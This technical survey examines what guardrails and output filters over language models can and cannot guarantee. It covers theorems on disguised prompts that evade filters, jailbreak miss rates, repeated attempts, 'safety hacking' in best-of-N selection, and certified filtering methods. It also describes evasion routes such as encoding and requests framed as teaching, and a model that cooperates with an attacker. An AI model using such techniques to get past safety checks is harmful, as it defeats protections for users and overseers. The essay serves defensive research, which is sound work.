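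In the preprint, Ball and colleagues concede that $M'$ may seem contrived, but note that contrived weaknesses have become real ones. In 2016, thieves took more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw that had seemed theoretical. That flaw was already in the contracts, but someone would have to build the weakness into $M'$, so the theorem is more worrying for a model from an untrusted supplier than for a developer's own model.

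Their experiments add little support. They tested two small guard models, Llama Guard 2 (8 billion parameters) and ShieldGemma (2 billion), on 1,097 jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of the plain prompts and ShieldGemma let through 79%. Across five kinds of encoding, the rates were 66% to 88% for Llama Guard 2 and 78% to 92% for ShieldGemma.

A lack of computing power doesn't explain these misses. In the encoded tests, the conversation the guards judged also contained the decoded request, so they didn't have to decode anything. In another test, Llama Guard passed 59% of the outputs it checked from a model with 3 billion parameters, less than half its own size, though some of those outputs may have been harmless. These two guards make many mistakes, which a better guard of the same size might avoid.

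Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, gave filters a growing budget of queries to the model. For every model and type of filter they tested, the rate of harmful output fell as the budget grew but levelled off above zero. This is weak evidence for a lasting limit, because the study used a list of keywords to identify harmful output, which can flag a harmless warning or miss a harmful answer in unusual words.

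### Would an equally powerful guardrail escape?

Gluch and colleagues confirm that the time-lock theorem doesn't rule out a filter as powerful as the model, but they see three problems with relying on one. If we trusted such a filter, we could use it in place of the model. If we didn't, we would have to align it, which is no easier than aligning the model. An attacker might also find prompts that fool the filter.

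The first two objections assume that the filter and the model do the same job. A filter only has to output "block" or "pass", so developers can train and test it on that one decision. It might reliably judge requests for software without being able to write good software. A faulty filter can let harm through or block useful text, but it cannot carry out a harmful plan of its own through one-word verdicts. The third objection is harder to answer, because more computation doesn't by itself remove a classifier's errors.

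Ball and colleagues prove two further theorems about models that cooperate with the attacker. The model either shares a secret key with the attacker or publishes a public key and keeps the matching private one. Under standard assumptions about encryption, no filter with a feasible running time can then detect the disguised prompts, even if it is slower than the model. These theorems are about deliberate sabotage, so they matter little to a developer who controls how the model is built.

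A two-stage guardrail in which a fast filter sends only suspicious prompts to a slow one would fail against $M'$, because the fast filter would clear nearly all the disguised prompts. However, the theorem does not cover Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage system, because its first stage reads the model's activations.

### Reading the model's activations

The theorem treats the model as a black box, so the filter has access only to its inputs and outputs. A probe, which reads internal activations, doesn't have to solve the puzzle, because $M'$ solves it to recover the harmful request and gives that request to $M$ in plain form. A probe attached to $M$ would then read the same activations as if the user had asked openly.

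This reply works against the $M'$ in the proof. A hostile designer might build another version that never represents the request in a form the probe recognises, and Ball and colleagues don't prove that access to the internals is enough. The probe that Zhang and colleagues tested on ordinary models is more encouraging, since it detected harmful answers while the models were still writing them. Dutt and colleagues tested a filter they call white-box, but it judges answers by risk, length and confidence and doesn't read activations.

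Ball and colleagues write in their published conclusion that filtering requires both computing power comparable to the model's and access to its internals. The prompt-filter theorem supports a weaker claim, because it rules out only filters that are both very fast and black-box. It might not apply to a filter that has just one of those properties.

### Refusing what the guardrail cannot read

A guardrail could refuse any prompt it cannot interpret. Gluch and colleagues describe a method of this kind that Goldwasser and others developed for classifiers in 2020. The method abstains on a new input if it finds two rules that both fit all the training examples but classify the input differently. With enough examples, it rarely abstains on ordinary inputs, and on adversarial inputs it usually either answers correctly or abstains.

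The guarantee requires the method to search a set of rules efficiently, and that set must include the correct rule. A fast filter couldn't meet both conditions if the correct rule involved solving time-lock puzzles. Refusing prompts therefore doesn't defeat $M'$. Its disguised prompts look perfectly readable, so a fast filter that rarely refuses ordinary prompts must also rarely refuse disguised ones.

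Refusing text the guardrail can't read is much more useful with an ordinary model, where encoded requests usually stand out. But it would also block honest users who send such text, for instance when they ask for help with encrypted files or unfamiliar data formats. If 2% of permitted prompts contained something the guardrail couldn't read, refusing them all would block 20,000 permitted prompts per million. Cunningham and colleagues' system flagged about 500 exchanges per million. A company might accept the higher rate for a few dangerous subjects, but probably not for a general assistant.

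### Can intelligence be separated from judgment?

In the preprint, Ball and colleagues draw a broader conclusion from the theorems, that an aligned AI system's intelligence "cannot be separated from its judgment". The published abstract omits this conclusion, and the argument for it is in an appendix. There they argue against a 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues for a "Scientist AI", a system that explains the world without pursuing goals and could check the actions of other AI systems. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a guardrail must be as intelligent as the system it checks, so Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would still use the untrusted system.

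One answer is that the untrusted system can act. A Scientist AI might be able to judge whether a plan is dangerous without being built or trained to carry it out. The two systems would then have different uses even if they were equally intelligent.

Ball and colleagues also argue that some outputs can be judged only by carrying them out. In their output-filter theorem, however, the model cannot look up the harm score either. If harm cannot be detected before it happens, moving the judgment inside the model would not reveal it, unless the model itself had hidden the harm. In that case, the model would have information about the danger, but developers would have little reason to trust its judgment.

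## What is left when a guardrail is placed over such a model?

A guardrail over a KL-regularised model lets through only the disallowed output that it fails to detect. The probability that such output reaches the user is the probability that the model generates disallowed output multiplied by the guardrail's miss rate. This can be as low as one in a million on ordinary prompts, but far higher when someone chooses prompts carefully or when a system generates many replies and returns the one with the highest reward.

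### What a perfect filter adds

Training with finite rewards makes disallowed output rarer without removing it. A perfect output filter removes it completely and keeps the relative probabilities of everything else. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, call the filtered version of a model $\pi$ its gold model:

$$g(y) = \frac{\pi(y)\,b(y)}{1-q}.$$

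Here $b(y)$ is 1 for a permitted output and 0 for a disallowed one, and $q$ is the model's disallowed mass on the prompt. So $g$ is the model conditioned on the output being permitted. A system can sample from $g$ by drawing outputs from the model until one is permitted, which takes $1/(1-q)$ draws on average. That is barely more than one draw if $q$ is 0.00002, but 1,000 if $q$ is 0.999.

Deleting banned words while the model writes does not give the same distribution as conditioning on permitted output. Suppose a model chooses between two openings with equal probability, and 90% of continuations contain a banned word after the first opening but none do after the second. Conditioning on permitted output lowers the probability of the first opening from 50% to about 9%, while deleting banned words as they come up leaves it at 50%.

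Training cannot always reproduce $g$ either. Kim and colleagues prove that for some models and some quickly checkable rules, no efficient next-token model matches $g$ exactly. The proof assumes P ≠ NP, the widely believed conjecture that some puzzles are much harder to solve than to check. In their proof, the model writes a hard puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and the rule permits only correct solutions. To match $g$, a next-token model would have to determine whether a solution exists while it is still writing the puzzle.

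The construction is artificial, but it supports a sensible way to combine training with a filter. Training can bring the model close to $g$ so that few draws fail, and the filter can then enforce the rule. The guarantee holds only if the filter checks the rule without error.

### Multiplying the two rates

Let $m$ be the guardrail's miss rate. If the system draws one reply per query and sends a refusal whenever the guardrail blocks it, the system delivers disallowed output with probability $qm$. In the earlier worked example, training left $q = 0.00002$, so with a guardrail that misses 5% of disallowed output, $qm$ is one in a million. A service that answered a million queries a day would deliver one disallowed output a day on average, with a 63% chance of at least one on any given day. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) likewise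 converts a failure probability per reply into an expected number of incidents.

Some systems might draw again after a block instead of refusing. If $f$ is the false-block rate, the probability of delivering disallowed output is then

$$\frac{qm}{qm + (1-q)(1-f)}.$$

On ordinary prompts this is almost the same as $qm$. But suppose 90% of replies to a prompt are disallowed, with $m = 5\%$ and $f = 1\%$. Refusing after a block then delivers disallowed output 4.5% of the time, while redrawing until a reply passes delivers it 31% of the time, because each new draw is another chance for the guardrail to miss.

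The miss rate in these formulas is the guardrail's miss rate on disallowed output that the trained model still produces, which may differ from its miss rate on a benchmark. Training suppresses outputs the reward model scores badly, so the disallowed outputs that remain are disproportionately ones the reward model failed to recognise. If the guardrail tends to make the same errors, it will miss many of them.

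Suppose that 30% of the reference model's probability mass is on disallowed output, and that both the reward model and the guardrail misclassify 5% of this mass as permitted. With a reward gap of $10\beta$, training removes almost all of the disallowed output that the reward model recognises, but not the rest. Disallowed output then makes up 2.1% of the trained model's probability mass and the guardrail misses 99.9% of it, so about one output in 48 is disallowed and gets past the guardrail. The same guardrail would have missed only 5% of the reference model's disallowed output.

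### Why the average misleads

The average of $qm$ over all traffic gives the number of incidents a company should expect. But a determined person can choose a prompt that raises both factors at once.

Suppose that one prompt in 100,000 comes from someone who has found wording that raises $q$ to 0.5 and $m$ to 0.8. Such a prompt delivers disallowed output 40% of the time. In a billion queries, these 10,000 prompts produce about 4,000 cases, and all the others together produce about 1,000. Multiplying the average $q$ over all prompts by the average $m$ would predict only 1,250 cases in total, which is too low because $q$ and $m$ are high on the same prompts.

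Experiments show that each factor can vary widely. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In Ball and colleagues' tests, the guardrail Llama Guard 2 missed far more prompts when they were encoded.

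Raising both the chance that the model writes harmful text and the chance that the guardrail misses it is harder than raising either alone. A prompt that pushes the model towards harmful text may be easy for the guardrail to detect, and an encoding that hides text from the guardrail may also cause the model to make mistakes. But some wording can plausibly raise both chances. If a request looks like part of a security course, the model is more likely to answer it, and the answer is more likely to look like teaching material, which the guardrail may allow.

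Repetition also helps someone who has found only a moderately good prompt. If $qm$ is one in 1,000 on that prompt, 1,000 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. Angell and colleagues sent 313 undisguised harmful requests to five small safety-trained models. When Llama 3.1 8B took the most likely token at each step, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

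The larger figures may be too high, because an automatic judge labelled which answers were harmful. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer on 63% of requests, even if the model never failed.

Companies can measure the average failure rate reasonably well when failures aren't too rare. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They used this to forecast how often each kind of misbehaviour would occur after release, and were generally within a factor of two to five. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 for a misbehaviour that occurred 35.2 times per 100,000.

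Their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour was about 3 in 100,000, which is 30 times the one-in-a-million rate in the example. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that such simulations lose resolution as events become rarer.

Another approach is to extrapolate from the worst prompts in a small sample. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that much of the risk often lies in the few queries most likely to elicit the behaviour, and that the highest probability of eliciting it rises predictably with the number of queries. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. The forecasts assume that later queries come from the same source as the sample, so they do not cover someone who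 studies each failure and adapts.

### Does surviving support create a floor?

Dutt and colleagues argue that a limited filter cannot bring harmful output to zero if training leaves it in the model's support. They define three things:

- Support-preserving alignment is any further training after which every output that the original model could produce still has a probability above zero. Exponential tilting is an example.
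- A bounded filter makes at most a fixed number of queries, here $k$, to the trained model for each prompt before it returns an output.
- The ideal eliminator is the original model conditioned on harmless output. It is what a perfect filter on the original model would give.

The analysis covers three kinds of access to the model. A black-box filter works from the model's outputs, a white-box filter can also use internal information, and a statistical-query filter can ask only for averages, such as the share of replies with some feature. The budget $k$ limits how often the filter consults the model, but not how well the filter judges a text.

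One of their theorems generalises the earlier result that tilting never changes which outputs a model can produce. Its proof is complete, but the theorem covers only the model's output before any filter acts.

According to the main proposition, which adds the filter, for every budget $k$ there is a rate above zero that harmful output cannot fall below, whichever bounded filter the system uses. This is false as written, because a filter that refuses every prompt makes no queries and lets no harmful output through.

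Useful filters can also be counterexamples to the proposition. If the policy bans a single word, a filter can draw one reply from the model, search it for the word, and refuse if the word is there. The filter never passes a forbidden text, even though the model's support still includes all of them. A forbidden text reaches the user only if both factors in the product $qm$ are above zero, and the model's support guarantees this only for $q$.

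The proposition does hold for a filter that must return one of $k$ sampled replies and may not refuse. If all $k$ are disallowed, which happens with probability $q^k$, even a perfect judge must return a disallowed reply. For $q = 0.3$, this probability is 0.8% with four samples and about four in a billion with 16, so it quickly becomes negligible as $k$ grows unless almost every reply is disallowed.

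The other formal claims have only proof sketches. One assumes, as most cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The claim is that for some artificial models, whose harmfulness depends on a secret key, every efficient black-box filter produces a distribution at least a fixed distance from the ideal eliminator's. This is plausible, and the sketch follows a standard pattern. But a large distance from the ideal does not imply harm, because a filter that refuses everything is also far from the ideal.

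Another claim gives a minimum rate of harmful output for statistical-query filters, proportional to $d$ divided by the number of queries. The VC dimension $d$ measures how complicated the possible definitions of harm are. The proof sketch inverts this ratio, so it does not establish the bound, and the claim again does not account for filters that refuse. Even if a corrected version were true, its bound would shrink towards zero as the number of queries grew, so it could not guarantee a fixed positive minimum. The last theorem combines the previous three and has the same gaps.

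### What the filter experiments found

Dutt and colleagues tested their argument on prompts about computer security, worded to look educational, and on unsafe prompts from a public dataset called PKU-SafeRLHF. They do not report how many prompts they used. The filters had budgets of 1, 4, 16 and 64 queries per prompt:

- The black-box filter sampled several replies and returned the one with the lowest risk score, based on keywords.
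- The white-box filter added rules about length and confidence to that score.
- The statistical-query filter spent part of its budget estimating typical risk scores, then accepted a reply that scored below a threshold.

The table gives the range across the three filters for each model.

| Model | Harmful rate, budget 1 | Budget 16 | Budget 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 42–45% | 28–31% | 26–29% |
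| Nemotron-Super (70 billion) | 31–33% | 18–21% | 15–19% |
| Nemotron-3-Super (120 billion) | 24–27% | 12–15% | 9–12% |

The paper describes the rates as levelling off above zero. The evidence for this is thin, because the rates were still falling by 2 to 3 percentage points between budgets of 16 and 64. For the largest model with the black-box filter, the rate fell from 12% to 9%, a relative drop of a quarter. Random variation may also be about as large as these changes. With a budget of one, the black-box and white-box filters presumably each returned their only candidate, so their rates should have been about the same, but they differed by 2 to 3 points.

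Rates this high probably mean that the filters often returned a harmful reply when a harmless one was available. The model's nonzero probability of producing harmful replies isn't enough to explain them, because a perfect judge with a budget of 64 candidates would leave 26% harmful output only if about a quarter of the prompts drew almost nothing but harmful replies. A larger budget supplies more candidates but doesn't improve the risk score, so the gains would probably run out.

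The replies that got through support this explanation. Many placed harmful content inside educational or analytical text, and others gave usable guidance with disclaimers. A stronger filter that also checked for exploit patterns and had a self-critique step still let some harmful output through. The defences in a small extra test of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and three other models did too. Dutt and colleagues accept that these rates are not definitive lower bounds, because they rest on keyword labels. But the experiments show that these particular filters miss a great deal.

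### Selecting the best reply can select the misses

Drawing more candidate replies can even increase the harm. Some systems draw $N$ replies, discard those that a safety filter rejects, and return the remaining reply with the highest learned reward. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) call it safety hacking when the selected reply passes the filter but is unsafe.

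Selection can raise the rate of delivered harm by at most a factor of $N$, because harm is delivered only if at least one of the $N$ candidates is a disallowed reply that the filter missed. If $qm$ is one in a million and $N$ is 100, the rate could reach one in 10,000, or about 100,000 cases in a billion queries instead of 1,000. The rate gets that high only if the reward model ranks those missed replies above all others.

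The result depends on how the safe and unsafe replies that pass the filter compare at the very top of the reward scale. Suppose that 1% of all draws are unsafe, pass the filter and score higher than any safe reply could. The chance of returning an unsafe reply is then at least 63% with 100 candidates and 99% with 500.

Wachi and colleagues prove that this chance approaches 1 as $N$ grows whenever the unsafe group has a sufficiently heavier upper tail, even if the filter and the reward model are very accurate on average. Kwa and colleagues prove a related result without a filter. If the errors in the reward have a much heavier tail than true quality, outputs chosen for extremely high reward are no better on average than ordinary ones.

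The mechanism is easiest to see in a simulation with known answers. Of all candidate replies, the filter correctly rejects 60% and passes 40%, made up of 39% that are safe and 1% that are unsafe. The safe replies have a true reward of 0.8 and the unsafe ones 0.2. The reward model adds random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe replies and 1.0 for unsafe ones.

With one candidate, 2.3% of the replies that pass the guardrail are unsafe. With 8,192 candidates, about 3,200 safe replies and about 82 unsafe ones pass. The best safe reply typically scores about 1.5 and the best unsafe one about 2.6, so the system almost always returns an unsafe reply. The average true reward falls from 0.786 to 0.200, although the learned reward of the chosen reply keeps rising.

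The controls isolate the cause. All the figures in this table are for 8,192 candidates.

| Method or change | Chance of returning an unsafe reply |
|---|---|
| Highest learned reward among replies that pass | 99.96% |
| The same, but the filter has no misses | 0 |
| The same, but reward errors are equally small for both groups | 0 |
| Random choice among replies that pass | about 2.5% |
| Regularised selection, penalty weight 0.02 | 15.2% |
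| Regularised selection, penalty weight 0.1 | 4.2% |
| Regularised selection, penalty weight 1.0 | 1.5% |

A large number of candidates, $N$, causes this failure only when the filter misses some unsafe replies and the reward model is more likely to overrate unsafe replies than safe ones.

Regularised selection keeps the choice close to a reference, here the distribution of replies that pass the filter. The penalty is the chi-squared divergence instead of KL. Chi-squared averages probability ratios, while KL averages their logarithms, so chi-squared penalises very large ratios much more heavily. The method also clips learned rewards, to between 0 and 4 in this simulation.

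Together, the clipping and the penalty limit how much more likely any reply can become. With a penalty weight of 1.0, the limit is a factor of five. Unsafe replies make up 2.5% of the replies that pass the guardrail, so their share cannot exceed 12.5%. The simulated rate is 1.5%, lower even than the 2.5% that random choice would give, because the unsafe replies have lower rewards on average.

Regularisation limits how much selection amplifies the filter's misses, but it cannot detect those misses. If unsafe replies also had higher rewards on average, regularised selection would still favour them.

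### Tests on language models and robots

Wachi and colleagues also tested the effect on 714 harmful prompts, generating up to 256 replies to each with Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. Llama Guard 3 filtered the replies, a reward model called Beaver ranked those that passed, and a separate classifier labelled them safe or unsafe. Among prompts with at least one passing reply, the share that received an unsafe reply rose from 9.1% when one reply was generated to 13.4% when 256 were.

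The increase came from the ranking. With 256 candidates, the system had only unsafe replies to choose from in 1.6% of cases. In another 11.7%, a safe reply was available but an unsafe one scored higher.

Replacing Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, while keeping the same replies and filter decisions, reduced the unsafe share to 6.8% with 256 candidates. Regularised selection with Skywork did slightly worse, at 8.7%. Safety hacking is therefore a possible but not certain result of this design, and developers can test for it by comparing the rewards of safe and unsafe replies that pass the filter. The classifier that labelled the replies also makes mistakes, so the exact rates are uncertain.

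Something similar happens in simulated robots. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a robot's control model propose several movements and used an imperfect simulator to predict which were safe. The system chose only among movements predicted to be safe, but it selected an unsafe one in 95 decisions when it had five candidates and in 161 when it had 75. These counts exclude decisions in which no candidate was predicted to be safe. Such decisions become rarer as candidates are added, which may explain part of the rise.

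Across all 60 tasks, under a rule that weighed safety against progress, increasing the number of candidates from one to 75 still slightly reduced the share of attempts with a safety violation, from 10.3% to 9.1%. With a perfect simulator, the share fell to 4.5%. Choosing among candidates at random with a preference for high scores, instead of always taking the top one, reduced violations by roughly two percentage points for each kind of simulator error.

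## What can a single guardrail guarantee?

A single guardrail can guarantee a low average miss rate on prompts that resemble the examples used to calibrate it. It can also guarantee that, for any prompt, each particular off-topic answer is very unlikely. Both guarantees depend on some judge of what counts as harmful or off-topic, and the average miss rate guarantee doesn't cover prompts from people who search for weaknesses.

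### Setting a threshold from labelled examples

A guardrail can give every output a harm score and block any output that scores at or above a threshold. A lower threshold blocks more permitted output, so a developer wants the highest threshold that keeps misses (disallowed outputs that get through) rare enough. The miss rate on the developer's own examples may differ from the rate on new outputs, and conformal risk control allows for this difference.

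The developer collects $n$ disallowed outputs and picks a target $\alpha$ for the expected loss. Here the loss is 1 if the guardrail passes a disallowed output and 0 if it blocks it, so the expected loss is the miss rate. If the guardrail misses $k$ of the $n$ examples at some threshold, that threshold is acceptable when

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

This is a special case of the rule in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), which applies to any loss with a known maximum. Adding one to $k$ treats the next output as if the guardrail had missed it.

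With 199 examples and a target of 5%, $k$ can be at most 9, so the developer sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest score and the guardrail misses the nine examples below it. If a new disallowed output comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 200. The guardrail misses it only if its score is among the ten lowest, so the chance of a miss is 10/200, or 5%.

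The argument holds even if the scores are inaccurate, but if they were random, the guardrail would have to block about 95% of permitted outputs to achieve the same miss rate.

The rule also sets a minimum number of examples. Even if the guardrail misses none of the $n$ disallowed examples, $1/(n+1)$ must be at most $\alpha$, so a target of 5% requires at least 19 examples and a target of one in a million requires 999,999. With fewer, the only setting the rule allows is to block everything.

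*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) specifies that the expectation covers both the calibration examples and the new one, so the 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. For about 46% of possible sets of 199 examples, the true miss rate at the chosen threshold would exceed 5%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%, the developer could allow at most four misses among the 199, instead of nine.

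The guarantee also requires that a stricter setting never increases the loss on any example. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) shows that without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target. A system that generates a new reply each time one is blocked can break the condition. Suppose its first reply is harmless with a score of 0.3 and its second is harmful with a score of 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 passes the harmless reply, but a stricter threshold of 0.2 blocks it and passes the harmful one.

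If the loss can rise at stricter settings, one repair is to replace the loss at each setting with the worst loss at that setting or any stricter one. This is safe but can be very cautious. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the condition that loss never rises at stricter settings matters because it keeps the chosen threshold stable when one example changes. Other stable procedures can therefore have guarantees too. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) extends the approach from filtering a model's outputs to adjusting how the model chooses them, where the expected loss may also rise at stricter settings.

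### Certifying a language model as the judge

A language model used as a guardrail often answers only "block" or "pass", so it gives no score to threshold. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) instead adjust the model's written instructions in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*. They look for instructions that pass as many benign queries as possible while keeping the miss rate below a chosen limit with 90% confidence.

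In their simpler procedure, they write 20 versions of the instructions and test each on labelled attacks not used to write them. They discard every version whose upper confidence bound on the miss rate exceeds the limit, then pick the most permissive of the rest. Testing 20 versions gives 20 chances for one to pass by luck, so each may have only a 0.5% chance of wrongly passing. Certifying a version that misses nothing then takes 51 attacks for a 10% limit and 528 for a 1% limit.

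The other procedure, CRISP, rewrites the instructions based on earlier test results. To avoid fitting them to the test examples, it uses only coarse information about how each version did on those examples. The table shows its results with GPT-5.4 mini as the judge on BIPIA, a collection of documents, some of which contain planted malicious instructions.

| Instructions | Attacks missed | Benign items passed |
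|---|---|---|
| Original, no certificate | 38% | 93% |
| CRISP, 10% limit | 1% | 78% |
| CRISP, 20% limit | 14% | 85% |
| CRISP, 30% limit | 18% | 89% |

Every certified judge stayed within its limit on fresh test data. For attacks of this general kind, the simpler procedure could certify nothing in four of 12 settings, while CRISP succeeded in all 12. But even a 10% limit would be far too loose for a subject such as chemical weapons.

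Jawad and colleagues also let an attacker make up to 100 attempts per item against judges based on GPT-4o mini, an older model. The version certified at 10% failed on at most 7% of items, but it passed only 58% of benign items in the ordinary test. One set of instructions written without a risk limit failed on 80% of items after 40 attempts. The 7% result is encouraging, but it isn't guaranteed because the certificate doesn't cover repeated attempts.

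### Checking a reply claim by claim

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) certifies a system that checks a reply while the model writes it. The system divides the text into claims, usually at full stops or line breaks, and a guardrail model scores the reply after each one. If the latest claim makes the reply look unsafe, the system deletes that claim and samples another. If it can't find a replacement that looks safe, it perturbs the language model's stored internal state to encourage a different continuation.

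To certify the system, Kang and colleagues run it on calibration prompts and average the guardrail's estimates of the probability that each reply is unsafe. They then add a margin for sampling error. With 500 prompts, an average estimate of 5% and a confidence level of 90%, their formula gives an upper bound of about 7%. A related test identifies settings that keep the average below a chosen target.

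The tests used two Llama models and harmful requests with added text meant to defeat the models' training. When the target was 10%, the measured risk stayed below it for every certified setting. Generating ten complete replies and choosing the safest took more than 40 seconds per request, while the claim-by-claim system took about seven, or under five when it reused stored computations.

In these results, "risk" means the guardrail model's own estimate of risk. If the guardrail confidently labels some harmful output safe, a system that keeps sampling until the guardrail approves an output can have a measured risk of zero and still give harmful replies. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends heavily on the classifier's quality.

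They also claim that, without the disturbance step, the system produces exactly the model's distribution conditioned on the guardrail's approval. This claim is false in general, and its proof leaves out a factor for redrawing. If an approved opening often leads to banned text, redrawing only the continuation leaves that opening as likely as before, whereas conditioning would make it less likely, as in the earlier example with two openings. The error doesn't affect the risk certificate, which uses the replies the system produces.

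### Guarantees at each token

Other methods restrict which tokens the model may choose next. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov et al., 2026) defines the value of a partial reply as the probability that the model would complete it safely. Its filter removes every next token that would bring the value below a threshold $c$ and rescales the probabilities of the rest. This changes the model's support, whereas exponential tilting would only make those tokens less likely.

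If the filter used the exact values, every partial reply it allowed would have a probability of at least $c$ of ending safely. A finished reply has a value of 0 or 1, so the filter could never complete an unsafe one. It would also always have a next token to allow on a prompt whose initial value was at least $c$, because the average value over the next tokens equals the current value.

Einbinder and colleagues also bound the share of safe replies that the filter would disturb. If the model answers every prompt safely with probability $p$, the bound is

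$$\frac{c}{1-c} \times \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

With $p = 0.9$, this is 11% for $c = 0.5$ and 2.8% for $c = 0.2$.

In practice, a small network estimates the values from the model's activations, so neither guarantee carries over directly. Conformal calibration on safe replies restores the limit on needless interventions, but the method has no corresponding guarantee for misses. If every sampled token falls below the threshold, the system picks the token with the highest estimated value and continues.

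The measured gains are still useful. Across three datasets, the share of harmless replies rose from 84% without intervention to 93.5%, from 76% to 93.5%, and from 86% to 92.5%. A method based on exponential tilting reached 90.5%, 79.5% and 88.5%, respectively. Llama 3.1 8B labelled replies for both training and evaluation, so these figures include its mistakes.

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) offers a stronger guarantee. A cost model scores each token by the harm it adds, and the system tracks how much of a fixed safety budget remains. Exhausting the budget counts as an infinite cost. If the best way of choosing tokens has a finite expected cost, it must exhaust the budget with probability zero, since any positive chance of an infinite cost would make the expectation infinite.

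This proof is sound, but it assumes that some way of choosing tokens stays within the budget and that the system finds the best one. Under those assumptions, every reply would stay within the budget. The working version replaces the infinite penalty with a large finite one, uses a learned estimate of future costs and searches a limited number of continuations. It kept 91.04% of replies within the budget for Alpaca 7B, which had no safety training, and 100% for Beaver 7B, which had. Ji and colleagues leave deliberate attacks to future work.

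### The frontier between misses and false blocks

Some guardrails check actions instead of replies. An AI agent sends emails, transfers money or edits files through tool calls, which are requests to run outside software. A runtime gate checks each call before it takes effect. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) shows that such a gate can enforce a rule without error if the facts the rule depends on are available and reliable, as with a daily cap on payments to one recipient. Rules such as "never email private information to outsiders" need a fallible judge.

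For a fallible judge, Ray applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result in statistics, to find the lowest possible false-block rate at every miss rate. The best rule blocks first the calls whose score is most typical of violations compared with permitted calls. Suppose the judge has only three possible scores:

| Score | Share of permitted calls | Share of violations |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 5% |
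| Medium | 15% | 25% |
| High | 5% | 70% |

If the gate blocks only calls with high scores, it misses 30% of violations and blocks 5% of permitted calls. If it also blocks calls with medium scores, it misses 5% of violations and blocks 20% of permitted calls. To miss only 1% of violations, it must also block 80% of calls with low scores, and it then blocks 84% of permitted calls.

No other rule or combination of rules that uses the same scores can do better, though a judge with better information could. This frontier gives the exact trade-off between safety and usefulness, but only for a fixed source of calls and a fixed judge.

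Conformal calibration is a way to choose a point near the frontier. To keep the chance of a violation to at most 5% over a 20-call task, the basic method divides 5% by 20 to get a target of 0.25% per call, which requires at least 399 examples of violations. Calibrating on whole tasks avoids this division.

Ray compared 23 judges on 132 short instructions, 35 of them malicious. At a target miss rate of 5%, calibration set every judge to block everything. This would have happened however good the judges were, because calibration used only half of the malicious instructions, and 17 or 18 examples are too few to meet a 5% target without blocking everything. At a 10% target, Gemma 2 9B, one of the better judges, missed 1% of malicious instructions but blocked 78% of permitted ones.

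Blocking a call can also change what an agent does next. After a block, one agent might stop while another tries a different violation, even if the two behave identically without a gate. Ray therefore reran an agent on 949 tasks with a gate in place. A strict gate cut successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4%, but it blocked 78% of calls, and task completion fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a paired comparison on 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without this gate and five succeeded only with it.

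### A bound that holds on every prompt

A company may want its medical chatbot to discuss only medicine. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) shows how to bound the probability of each off-topic answer, whatever the user writes. The method pairs the main model $L$ with a small guide model $G$, which is trained only on text from the permitted domain and never sees the prompt.

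The main model proposes an answer $y$ of $N$ tokens to prompt $x$, and the system accepts it only if

$$\frac{L(y \mid x)}{G(y)} \le 2^{kN},$$

where $k$ sets how strict the filter is. If it rejects the answer, it can try again, up to $T$ draws in all, before declining to reply.

The guarantee follows directly. With one draw, the system either never returns $y$ or returns it with probability $L(y \mid x)$, which the rule has just limited to $2^{kN}G(y)$. With up to $T$ draws the limit is at most $T$ times as large. The probability that the system returns $y$ is therefore at most

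$$T \times 2^{kN} \times G(y).$$

This expression does not depend on the prompt. A manipulative prompt can make the main model more likely to give an off-topic answer, but that increases the ratio, so the filter rejects the answer.

For example, suppose $k = 2$ and $T = 1$, so the filter allows a ratio of 4 per token. An off-topic answer of ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.01 under the guide, appears with probability at most $0.04^{10}$, or about one in 95 trillion. If the main model gives each token a probability of 0.1, the ratio is 10 per token and the filter rejects the answer. If the main model gives the same probability to each token of an on-topic answer, and the guide gives each 0.05, the ratio is 2 and the answer passes.

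This bounds a likelihood ratio, like the limit of $\exp(R/\beta)$ for exponential tilting. The tilting limit holds only if training reaches the optimum, and it is measured against the reference model's output for the same prompt. Here a filter enforces the limit on every answer, measured against a model that no prompt can influence. The rule adapts Vyas and colleagues' method for limiting copying, with the guide as the safe model.

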